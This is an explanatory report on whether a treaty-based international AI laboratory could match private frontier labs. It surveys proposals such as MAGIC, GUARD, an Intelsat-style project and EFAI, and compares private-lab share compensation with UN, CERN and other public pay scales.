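# Could an Intergovernmental AI Laboratory Match Private Labs in Talent and Speed?

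## What the proposed laboratory is and what it would have to match

A joint laboratory is an AI laboratory that several states create by treaty and jointly own and oversee. Researchers and think tanks have proposed many versions since 2023, often under the name "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics centre near Geneva. It would build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Private companies build these models now, and most of the leading companies are American. Some proposers want a joint laboratory so that smaller countries need not depend on these companies. Others think advanced AI is too dangerous for companies to race to build, and they would make the joint laboratory the only one in the world allowed to develop it.

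CERN is the usual comparison because its member states pooled money and expertise to do physics on a scale that, as Chatham House observes, no single country could have reached. But CERN never had to keep up with a company doing the same work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) contrasts states' leading role in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications with how little they have done in AI. A joint laboratory would be a late entrant to a field that private firms already dominate.

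### What a frontier lab does

A frontier lab trains very large models and sells access to them. During training, computers process huge amounts of text, images and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers improve. Compute is the processing power this takes, and engineers measure the total for a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. A lab runs many small experiments before it commits to a large run. Afterwards it trains the model further on particular skills, checks it for errors and dangerous abilities, and releases it. By then its staff are usually working on the next model, because rivals release new ones within months.

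How fast a lab completes this loop depends on people, money, compute and quick decisions. People matter because much of the craft is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and is learned by working beside those who have it. Researchers with this knowledge have a strong outside option (the best job available to them elsewhere). Companies retain them with shares that vest, meaning the shares become theirs gradually over several years. Private labs get money from investors and customers. Many international organisations depend on assessed contributions, the share of the budget that each member state must pay, and members sometimes fall behind on these payments, leaving arrears.

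The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. A joint laboratory without the United States would start with little of that capacity.

The laboratory would also have to match private labs in making decisions, a requirement that is easier to overlook. Somebody has to choose whether to abandon a training run that is going badly, which team gets the chips next month, and whether a model is fit for release. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the fastest phases of developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can) to a military campaign, which he says can't be run by issuing regulations and depends on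 commanders in the field using their judgment. A company can leave such judgments to its executives, but the governments that own a joint laboratory would first have to agree on how much of that power to hand over.

### The main proposals

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the most far-reaching design, a consortium that would be the only laboratory legally allowed to build frontier models. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of compute. Cloud companies, which already track the size of the jobs they host, would refuse any above the limit, and export controls on chips would restrain countries that stayed out.

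The researchers would work in a highly secure facility in a neutral country (Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore) under compartmentalisation, which limits each worker to the secret information their own task needs. They would start with models at the level of GPT-4, the strongest at the time, and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. They would move on to more capable models only if they succeeded. Hausenloy and colleagues expect exclusive resources, cutting-edge research, reputation and funding to draw the best people. They concede that many separate research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one centre, and suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs as a compromise. They leave aside whether states would agree to any of this.

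*Taking control* (2023) adopts MAGIC and adds that its supporters think a slow laboratory could survive because a worldwide cap on compute would leave the consortium with nobody to race. *A Narrow Path*, a later plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a similar laboratory called GUARD. The plan would first block the development of superintelligence for 20 years, then set up international institutions, including GUARD, a joint laboratory with a ban on competitors. One commenter on the plan suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions as companies do, which would make industry more likely to accept it and the laboratory more productive.

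William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research institute Forethought, has proposed a more commercial design modelled on Intelsat, the treaty organisation that built a global satellite network and gave its member states votes according to what they invested. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the votes, and the other founders would share 15%. Countries that keep the rules would share 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%.

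The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to train models instead of using its own staff. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. This is close to a contractor-operated laboratory, which a government owns and pays for but a university or company runs and staffs. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and says he does not plan to pursue it further.

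Under his rules, the United States alone could carry any ordinary vote. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The founders together hold 67% of the votes, just enough to reach two-thirds without other members. Major decisions include choosing the contractor and deciding when a model goes into use, so some decisions that determine how fast the laboratory moves would go through the slower procedure.

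The European version assumes no ban and no American participation. In *CERN for AI*, the International Center for Future Generations asks the European Union for a single research site, one to five separate computing centres, and leaders who can recruit quickly. It puts the budget at €30–35 billion over three years. The Paris Peace Forum's blueprint addresses a wider group of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that would pool chips, talent and data. It cites both CERN and Airbus as precedents. Both proposals start from the premise, shared by Brookings in *Middle power AI agency* (2026), that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone.

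The phrase "CERN for AI" now covers many different designs. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts other scholars' visions into five organisational concepts and proposes testing each with Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that examines the pressure on a firm from rivals, newcomers, substitutes, suppliers and customers. That test suits a laboratory that has to compete in a market, but fits badly if the law has closed down its rivals.

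### Three standards of success

Whether a joint laboratory could keep up depends on what its founders do about everyone else.

If private labs stay legal and well funded, the joint laboratory has to match them in every respect, because it bids for the same researchers, buys the same chips and loses users whenever its model falls behind. The European and bridge-power plans are meant to compete on these terms. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* aims to reach the frontier and then track or surpass it, by sharing the expensive first stage of training and focusing research on areas where scale matters less. It also argues that high-value industries have an unmet demand for reliable AI. If that demand is real, a laboratory could succeed with a model somewhat behind the best, though it would be competing on reliability instead of matching private labs at the frontier.

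States could instead forbid nothing and give the joint laboratory enough money and compute to put it well ahead of its competitors. It could then slow down for as long as its lead lasted. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes doing this in steps. An American-led partnership of allied states and companies would run a pilot project, investment would grow if the pilot went well, and the remaining projects would then merge into it. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, also favours merging the frontier efforts into one secure project. Bostrom grants that a truly massive international project would absorb a good part of the world's compute and talent, but he thinks no version feasible today would be big enough to gain a commanding lead through size alone.

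The test for a monopoly developer is how it fares against breakout, in which an outside group builds a forbidden frontier model despite the ban, and against the progress of any country that never signed. The speed of private labs no longer matters. Hausenloy and colleagues say MAGIC's task is to build models as safely as possible rather than as soon as possible. MacAskill's plan falls between a lead and a monopoly, because its members stop outside frontier training but China or another state might carry on. The oversized training runs are meant to keep the project ahead of any such state.

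Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a ban is possible. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for an international inspection agency instead of a joint laboratory, which its writer would support only if it came with a credible pause.

### A moving target

The compute limits in the proposals give a rough idea of the pace. In October 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues suggested that nobody outside MAGIC should train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit they chose with the frontier models of the day in mind. Belfield put the largest training run yet at 10²⁶. In January 2026 the draft treaty in the Forethought note set its limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times the MAGIC figure 27 months later. People chose the two limits for different purposes, so the thousandfold rise does not measure how much models grew, but it does suggest how quickly a limit in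 a treaty could become outdated. Hausenloy and colleagues had expected to lower their limit over time, as better algorithms got more out of each operation.

Estimates of the money and hardware needed are also rising. MacAskill writes that on present trends the largest single training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The International Center for Future Generations estimated in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that Europe would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" to compete with the leading companies by 2026. That date has arrived, and a laboratory that takes two years to negotiate and another to staff would have to match the companies as they will be three years from now.

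### Bostrom's objection

Bostrom doubts that a treaty body could compete, because international governance organisations are "often slow and may not be capable of running a globally competitive AGI project". He adds that no such organisation runs a frontier AGI effort and that, as far as is publicly known, no national government does either. He also thinks such a body would be hard to start, since treaties take a long time to agree, its legal structure would be untested, unlike ordinary company law, and the people with power and money have little reason to fund it. He expects secrets to be hard to keep with staff from nearly 200 countries.

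The absence of an international frontier lab is weaker evidence against the proposal than it sounds, because no international body has tried to run one and failed. The same is true of national governments, none of which has run a frontier lab either. Bostrom doubts that a "CERN for AGI" could compete with the rapid development of a company or a national Manhattan Project for AI. He worries that shared control would slow the lab's work, not that governments are slow as such, and he thinks national projects would also be slow to start.

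He defends a rival plan, "open global investment", in which one or several companies would build AGI within government rules, and people and states around the world would buy their shares. He objects that an American Manhattan Project for AI would need huge public funding, appeal less to the people who now run and own AI companies, and leave out 95.8% of humanity. He argues that a CERN for AGI would also be costly, slow to start and unfamiliar in legal form, and would add problems of secrecy and pace. He concedes that it would be fairer and perhaps more acceptable to the great powers.

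An Intelsat for AGI comes closer to his own plan, since members expect a return and their influence depends on their contributions. He still thinks the treaty would take longer than setting up a company, that many governments would struggle to find the money, and that AI firms would rather pursue AGI themselves than take contract work. He sees two advantages: an intergovernmental project would have greater legitimacy, and its profits need not be taxed mainly by one host country.

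None of these models would remove competitors unless states also signed a binding ban, and Bostrom thinks it very questionable whether the will for one exists at present. If it did, he asks why states would not accept the same arrangement around a company whose shares they can buy. He suggests a partial answer, that China might close its own projects for a joint body but not for an American firm.

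MacAskill's design answers part of the objection. Having few founders, an American majority on ordinary questions and experienced companies as contractors should all save time. The drawback is that the project would move fast largely because one member could overrule the rest. MacAskill still lists bureaucracy among his main hesitations and says it could cause the project to fall behind competitors.

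### What governments have backed so far

By December 2026 governments had shown more interest in overseeing frontier AI together than in building it together. On 22 September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), which counts 20 countries and the EU, calls the statement "just a call to action". It also reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked like-minded countries in a speech to form coalitions to build AI as well as govern it. In October CERN itself turned to a private lab, the French company Mistral. Under a statement of intent described in CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*, Mistral gains access to CERN's data and the two develop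 a model for collider physics, with no budget or timetable yet.

The closest thing to a joint laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research lab that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) puts its initial resources at more than €1 billion, of which private partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. That sum includes cash, computing time and engineering help, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. A consortium of the states would be the lab's shareholder, and the lab would hire researchers, choose projects and allocate the compute. Work should start in 2027, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska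 dołącza do technologicznej szarży*.

EFAI is based on a consortium under EU law rather than a new treaty. It plans to study subjects such as models of the physical world and new learning methods, which are too long-term for venture capital and too costly for universities, rather than try to match private labs at their own work. The participating countries plan to add 100 million hours of time on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) each year. About 11,400 processors running day and night would supply that. The estimate for a competitive European laboratory is 200,000 superchips with two such processors each, so EFAI's public allotment is about one thirty-fifth of that capacity. Libnanews notes that the usefulness of the hours will depend on which machines the states offer and whether researchers can gather enough of them for one large experiment.

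## How private labs pay and keep researchers

The private labs that a joint laboratory would compete with for researchers pay them mostly in shares. One of the firmest figures for pay in the field comes from the accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the subsidiary employed an average of 110 people and spent £258 million on them. BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, a summary of a Guardian report, puts salaries at £87 million and shares at £168 million, or roughly £790,000 in salary and £1.5 million in shares per person. The average total a year earlier was £1.1 million. A public laboratory that matched only the salaries would offer about a third of the package.

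### What an offer contains

Salary is the easiest part of private labs' pay for a government to match, if it is willing to set aside public pay scales. Anthropic advertises base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers (a senior grade), according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). OpenAI offered $555,000 a year plus shares for a "Head of Preparedness" to work on the risks of AI, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*.

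Shares come in two main forms. An option lets an employee buy a share later at a price the company sets when it makes the grant, so the employee gains if the shares rise above that price. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise of a share once the employee meets certain conditions. Anthropic's early staff received options. Those outstanding at the end of 2023 let holders buy at 52 cents a share on average, and those granted in 2024 at $1.30, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report that draws on the company's listing documents. When Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026, the gain on a 52-cent option was nearly 160 times its purchase price.

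Most of Anthropic's RSUs vest over four years of service, and until the listing, vesting also required the company to go public, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. An employee who leaves after one year normally gives up the shares for the other three. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $46 billion had not yet vested.

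Bonuses help where vesting works poorly. A signing bonus can make up for the unvested shares a recruit gives up by leaving their old employer. A retention bonus pays people to stay while a rival is trying to hire them.

Employees of an unlisted company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange, so they can be rich on paper but short of cash. A tender offer gives them a way to sell, because the company or its investors offer to buy a certain number of shares at a set price. In April 2026 Anthropic completed a tender offer for about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, or $4.66 billion in all, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Both current and former employees could sell. In June, *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) put the amount that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out at $14 billion. Anyone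 who sold in Anthropic's April offer received less than a third of the November listing price. Tender offers still help with recruiting, because candidates who have seen other employees sell their shares have more reason to accept shares in place of salary.

### The bidding since 2023

In 2023 the labs were small and mostly needed to hire quickly. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 that year and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770, and attributes the pace to the billions the two companies had raised. The people who joined then received shares at very low prices, and many of them now have the most to lose by leaving.

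Competition for individual researchers increased sharply in the summer of 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was offering senior people at rival labs packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases up to $1 billion. More than 20 OpenAI employees moved to Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT.

OpenAI responded in August with one-off bonuses for some of its research and engineering staff, a few of them worth millions. Later it told staff that it would drop a rule that made new employees wait six months before any shares began to vest. Such a waiting period, often called a cliff, protects an employer from people who join, collect some shares and leave. Jacobs, in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*, describes it as standard in Silicon Valley. Dropping it makes an offer more attractive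 to recruits who fear the job won't work out, but it also gives new employees less reason to stay through the first six months. OpenAI apparently decided that attracting recruits mattered more.

By then OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee for a staff of roughly 4,000, or around $6 billion a year. The Journal compared OpenAI with 18 large technology companies, using data from the pay research firm Equilar, and found that its average was about 34 times what those companies had paid in the year before they listed. The awards were on course to equal 46% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025, compared with 33% at Palantir, 15% at Google and 6% at Facebook before their listings. According to investor documents, the annual total was projected to grow by about $3 billion a year until 2030, to around $21 billion. These numbers are based on documents that the Journal obtained, and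 Jacobs notes that OpenAI declined to comment.

According to its filing with the American securities regulator, Anthropic's expense for share-based pay rose from $286 million in the first half of 2025 to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Neither figure includes restricted stock units (RSUs), which the company could not record as an expense until it was likely to go public. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has yet to record $23.7 billion in RSU expense, spread over an average of about two years, and another $3.1 billion for other awards. From the end of 2024 to September 2026, the workforce grew from about 940 to 5,300, or about 200 people a month.

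### Stars and ordinary researchers

The billion-dollar offers went to very few people, so they are a poor guide to what a joint laboratory would have to pay most of its staff.

| Pay | Who receives it | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of dollars, rarely up to $1 billion | A few senior people courted by Meta in 2025 | Press report (NDTV Profit) |
| About $1.5 million a year in shares | Average of some 4,000 OpenAI employees, 2025 | Press report of investor documents (Jacobs) |
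| About £2.3 million a year in total | Average of 110 OpenAI employees in Britain, 2025 | Company accounts (Ingham) |
| $320,000–405,000 base salary, before shares | Staff software engineers at Anthropic, 2026 | Advertised range (Fore) |
| $140,000–190,000 salary, before shares | An administrative assistant to Anthropic's leaders, 2024 | Advertised range (The Business Times) |

A few very large awards can raise these averages considerably. A single $100 million award in one year adds $25,000 to the average at a company with 4,000 employees. A typical OpenAI researcher might therefore receive well under $1.5 million in shares. But the average also includes support staff, so it could equally understate what researchers receive.

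Joining early can matter more than seniority. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, told Reuters that a junior employee who joined Anthropic early should do better than a senior one who arrived just before the listing. An administrative job at Anthropic in 2024 came with shares as "a major component of the total compensation".

The filing gives total gains but doesn't show how they divide among employees, so outsiders have to estimate. Hill estimates that 598 employees other than the founders will each hold at least $100 million in shares, and at least $60 billion together. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees have vested shares worth $1 million or more before tax. Both firms use models built on public information, and Reuters could not verify either result. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, is on record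 as receiving 14 million options in 2024 with an exercise price of $1.30 each. They are worth about $1 billion at the listing price, before subtracting the exercise price and tax.

### Why a body without shares cannot copy this

Suppose OpenAI gave a researcher shares worth $2 million in March 2026, when investors valued the company at $852 billion. In September it was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At that price the same shares would be worth

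$2 million × 1,400 ÷ 852 ≈ $3.3 million.

Markets then cooled, and OpenAI completed the first $11 billion of the round in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. The grant was then worth about $2.9 million. At the original target of $1.5 trillion, reported in CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, it would have been worth $3.5 million. The new shares also dilute the grant slightly. If the round reaches $20 billion, and the $1.25 trillion already includes that money, the new investors will own 1.6% of the company, which reduces the grant's value by about $50,000.

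If the grant vested on a four-year schedule like Anthropic's, the researcher would own a quarter of the shares after one year, worth about $730,000 at the November price, and would lose about $2.2 million by leaving. The loss would be $1.5 million if the company's value had not changed. The increase in value would therefore raise the cost of leaving by $700,000, without OpenAI having to negotiate with the researcher or spend any cash.

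A joint laboratory could match the schedule of OpenAI's grant by promising $2 million in cash over four years. Matching the grant's growth would cost more. The grant grew because investors came to value the company more highly, and they and the other shareholders bear the cost. If the laboratory promised to raise its payments in line with AI share prices, its member states would have to supply the extra money, possibly in a year when their budgets were already tight. Giving 1,000 researchers grants like this one would cost roughly $730 million a year at the November price. The private pledges to EFAI, only partly in cash, average €160 million a year, roughly a quarter of that.

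Companies can also use their shares to hire whole teams. A lab can acquire the firm that employs a team, pay in its own shares and put the team on a new vesting schedule. A joint laboratory would have to ask its members to fund such an acquisition.

Cash does have the advantage of a known value. Anthropic's shares fell by about a fifth, from $111.50 at the opening of their first day of trading to $88.30 at the close on 20 November, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). A cautious researcher with a family might reasonably prefer a guaranteed $2 million to shares with a paper value of $2.9 million. A joint laboratory could therefore compete for some researchers while offering somewhat less than the paper value of a private package.

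The objection is strongest against a laboratory on the CERN model, which has no owners apart from states and nothing to sell. MacAskill's plan relies on existing companies, so researchers could stay with their employers and keep their shares. The laboratory would also have its own equity, some of which the founders could in principle set aside for staff.

### What the stock listings change

Anthropic's listing raised $81 billion and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it has promised. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the company's first published results. After that, most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many will wait 60 days between making a plan and selling under it. The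 rule is meant partly to let executives discuss sensitive matters with staff without worrying about insider trading.

These limits slow selling but do little to keep people at the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* shows that the agreement restricting sales covers former employees as well as current ones. An employee who resigns is therefore still bound by it but keeps any vested shares. Only unvested shares give people a financial reason to stay. Once the restrictions ease during 2027, people who joined in 2021 or 2022 will be able to sell enough to live on for the rest of their lives.

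This gives a joint laboratory an opening, because many of the most experienced researchers will be able to change jobs without worrying about pay. New recruits will also receive less lucrative offers. A person who joined Anthropic at 52 cents a share saw the price rise about 160-fold, while someone who receives shares at $83 would double their money only if the company's value reached about $3 trillion. Marcelo Ballve, head of research at Sacra, expects Anthropic to reserve share grants at hiring for top talent now that it is public. If he is right, a joint laboratory will find engineers and support staff easier to hire, but leading researchers will remain about as expensive as before.

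Employees also have a small say in the company, which a treaty body could copy more easily. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares for staff other than the founders. These shares have no financial value but let staff vote on a few limited matters.

OpenAI is not yet public, so its employees depend on tender offers to turn their shares into cash. The company announced in June that it had filed confidentially to list, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and later delayed the plan. Its president, Greg Brockman, told a conference in November that it wanted to go public when the time was right. In *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*, Ryan expects a listing in 2027. A researcher who expects a listing within months has a reason to put off leaving.

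### What the money buys

Meta's hiring campaign is the closest thing to a test of whether very large offers work, but its results are hard to interpret. About 20 of some 4,000 people at OpenAI, or one in 200, left for Meta. Meta chose whom to approach, and the acceptance rate, which would be the most useful figure for a joint laboratory, can't be calculated without knowing how many people refused. The departures do show that share awards averaging $1.5 million were not enough to keep everyone a rival badly wanted.

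The campaign affected OpenAI beyond those 20 people, as the company paid bonuses to employees who had not left and changed its vesting rules for everyone. A joint laboratory that poached a few well-known researchers could provoke the same response, which would make the next hire more expensive. Other labs could also poach its researchers, and it would have no shares to offer to keep them.

Large grants may keep researchers only for a while. Those who came for the money might leave when someone offers more, or when they have made enough. It is too early to know whether Meta's mid-2025 recruits will stay for a full term, because they have been there for at most a year and a half and a four-year vesting schedule would not finish until 2029.

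Anthropic's leaders seem to have a similar worry. Fore cites an Axios report that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has reportedly expressed concern about whether staff committed to the mission will stay amid so much money. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy with worthless shares. A joint laboratory might also have to slow or stop its work on safety grounds, but its researchers would not lose a fortune if it did, so its managers would have less reason to ask the question.

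## What a treaty organisation can pay

The member states of an international organisation approve a scale of grades and salaries for its staff, and managers place each recruit on that scale. A joint laboratory that followed this practice could not raise an offer just because a private lab had made a better one. What it could pay would depend on how high the scale went and how easily its members could change it.

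### How the UN scale works

The main rule on pay, the Noblemaire principle, dates from 1921, when the French diplomat Georges Noblemaire chaired a League of Nations committee on the organisation of its secretariat. According to Wikipedia's *Noblemaire principle*, pay must be high enough to attract recruits from every member state, including the one with the highest salaries. The UN applies the rule by comparing its pay with that of the best-paid national civil service, in practice the American federal one. That works for an economist who might otherwise join a finance ministry, but it leaves out the private companies where a frontier AI researcher would otherwise work.

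UN specialists hold grades P-1 to P-5, with directors (D-1 and D-2) above them. Since January 2026, base pay has run from $86,027 to $108,485 in grade P-4 and from $103,165 to $126,441 in P-5, according to the *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories* from the International Civil Service Commission (ICSC), which regulates UN pay. These amounts are net of "staff assessment", an internal charge that takes the place of income tax. A P-5 on the lowest step, for example, has a gross salary of $133,807, from which the UN deducts $30,642 to leave $103,165. Most countries do not tax UN salaries. The United States taxes its own citizens on theirs, and the UN refunds the tax.

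A post adjustment then raises pay to reflect the cost of living in each city. Pagan (2026), in *Impact on the post adjustment classification of duty stations*, gives the example of a P-4 official in Paris on step VI with a spouse or dependent child. In January 2026, base pay was $7,949 a month, and the Paris multiplier of 56.2 added 56.2%, or $4,467. A family allowance of 6% of the combined amount added $745. After a pension contribution of $1,414, the official received $11,747, or €10,079, a month. Base pay had just risen by 1.6%, but the official gained almost nothing because the commission cut the multiplier to match.

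Changing this system takes years. In 2021 and 2022, the UN General Assembly passed the resolutions that led to the current review of pay and benefits. The commission agreed its recommendations in July 2026, and they would take effect in July 2027 if the Assembly consents, according to *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly* (2026) by FICSA, a federation of UN staff associations. The commission also froze net pay in New York while it studies the margin that governs UN salaries, work due to run until July 2028. FICSA opposed the freeze and argues that it will erode pay worldwide because New York is the base for the whole system. By contrast, OpenAI answered Meta's recruiting drive with bonuses within the same summer.

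### Organisations with their own scales

A new treaty organisation could set its own pay outside the UN system, as CERN does. CERN's member states can change its pay quickly. Its Council decided on salary changes in December 2025 that took effect on 1 January, according to CERN's *Staff Rules and Regulations*. Minimum starting salaries run from CHF 4,916 a month in grade 2 to CHF 10,845 in grade 7 (about CHF 130,000 a year), according to CERN's *Pay, Benefits, and Support*. A research fellow with a new doctorate receives CHF 6,911 a month. These amounts are tax-free, and staff can also receive family allowances, help with school fees and a pension based on pay and years of service. The pension rewards long careers, so it would do less to attract a researcher who planned to stay for three years.

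CERN's senior staff cost considerably more. For budget estimates, CERN puts the average cost of a grade 10 employee at €36,300 a month, or about €436,000 a year, including pension and health insurance.

At ITER, the international fusion reactor project in southern France, net annual salaries on the 2024 scale start at €117,788 for grade P-5 and €139,409 for P-6. These grades do not correspond to the UN's. ITER pays 14% of gross salary into each employee's pension account, on top of the employee's 7%. It also pays up to €11,877 a year for each child in higher education. Under an agreement between ITER and France, staff owe no French income tax on their salaries, although the salary still counts when the tax authorities set the rate on any other income. A joint laboratory would need a similar agreement with its host country.

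Treaty bodies can pay more than this. The top grade at the Council of Europe Development Bank reaches €19,741 a month, or about €237,000 a year, according to its *Basic salary scale 2026* (2026). The founding states of a joint laboratory could write a higher scale into its rules from the start, provided their parliaments accepted researchers earning more than ministers.

### What public AI bodies pay now

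Some public bodies already compete for AI specialists. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares base pay for senior technical roles. It reports $52,000 to $109,000 at the EU AI Office, which enforces much of the EU's AI law, and $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies and tests frontier models for the British government. The range is $200,000 to $340,000 at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and $241,000 to $422,000, excluding shares, at the European offices of leading AI companies.

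Official sources support the gap between Brussels and London, though the EU figures need correction. The European Commission's latest call for staff, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), lists contracts for technology specialists in function group IV. Starting salaries in this group have run from €4,449 to €8,250 a month since July 2025, according to *Remuneration* (2025), a pay guide from Fusion for Energy, the EU body that manages Europe's share of ITER. That is €53,000 to €99,000 a year, or $62,000 to $115,000 at the exchange rate in Pagan's example. Gardhouse and colleagues used the 2024 scale, before the 3% rise recorded in Union Syndicale's *2025 Annual update*. Without that rise, the lowest salary would be about €51,800 a year, so their $52,000 may be an unconverted euro amount.

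These figures also cover only one kind of contract. Permanent EU officials have a separate scale, on which grade 12 starts at €14,604 a month, according to the European Union's *2025 annual update of the remuneration and pensions* (2025). A specialist starting in that grade would earn about €175,000 a year before the EU's own tax.

Employment conditions may put off as many candidates as the pay. European Commission contracts last one year at first and six at most, and candidates must be EU citizens who know two of its official languages. The Commission can also postpone or stop hiring if its budget changes. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributed the EU AI Office's trouble hiring to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent the member states. The office has since grown to more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence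 Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It filled these posts despite low pay, but the headcount does not show whether its first choices accepted.

The UK AI Security Institute's September 2026 advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, gives a pay range of £65,000 to £145,000. At $1.32 to the pound, the top is about $191,000, a little above the figure in *Regulating AI Agents*. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles.

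### What a researcher would take home

Comparing these salary ranges before tax understates what a treaty organisation can offer. Suppose a senior researcher is choosing between a UN-scale job in Paris, at grade P-5, step VI, and a job at a private lab in London. The UN base salary is $112,861, and the post adjustment raises it to about $176,000, free of national income tax for most staff. The private lab pays £250,000 ($330,000), the middle of the range for companies' European offices. Income tax and National Insurance take about £106,000, leaving £144,000 ($190,000). The private salary is nearly twice the UN pay before tax, but only 8% higher after tax.

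A $2 million share grant that vests evenly over four years adds $500,000 a year, or $265,000 after tax at 47%, even if the share price stays flat. The private researcher then takes home about $455,000, or 2.6 times as much as the UN researcher.

| Job | Annual pay before tax | Approximate take-home pay |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, top level | $191,000 | $117,000 |
| UN scale in Paris, P-5 step VI | Tax-free | $176,000 |
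| Private lab in London, middle of salary range | $330,000 | $190,000 |
| Private lab in London, top of salary range | $422,000 | $239,000 |
| Middle of salary range plus $500,000 in shares | $830,000 | $455,000 |
| OpenAI's British arm, average salary in 2025 | $1.04 million | $568,000 |
| OpenAI's British arm, average salary and shares | $3.0 million | $1.6 million |

The table uses English tax rates for the London jobs and leaves out family allowances, pension contributions and the difference in living costs between the two cities. Adjusting for these would not close the gap in the last two rows.

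The near-tie on salary alone depends on the private-lab figures, which Gardhouse and colleagues took from Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, websites that collect individual salary reports. OpenAI's British arm paid an average salary more than twice the top of that range, though one-off bonuses may have raised that average in 2025. A treaty organisation could therefore compete on salary with an ordinary offer from a private lab, but probably not with one from OpenAI. Even matching the top of the range would mean paying researchers as much as a UN director on the highest step, who would take home about $240,000 in Paris.

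### Ways round the scale

A joint laboratory could keep an ordinary pay scale and add a technical allowance, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. The institute's most senior researchers have the same base salary as those one level below, £74,605, but receive a further £70,395 as an allowance. According to the institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, staff can spend the allowance like any other pay. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base salary, so the allowance costs less than an equal rise in base pay.

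A similar allowance on the P-5 salary would bring take-home pay to about $340,000, which is more than the after-tax pay from any salary in the private range. Member states would have to approve it, but probably only once, and the laboratory would stay independent because it would still pay everyone itself. The allowance would make pay less fair, since a lawyer or security officer in the same grade would earn about half as much, and their staff association would have good reason to object.

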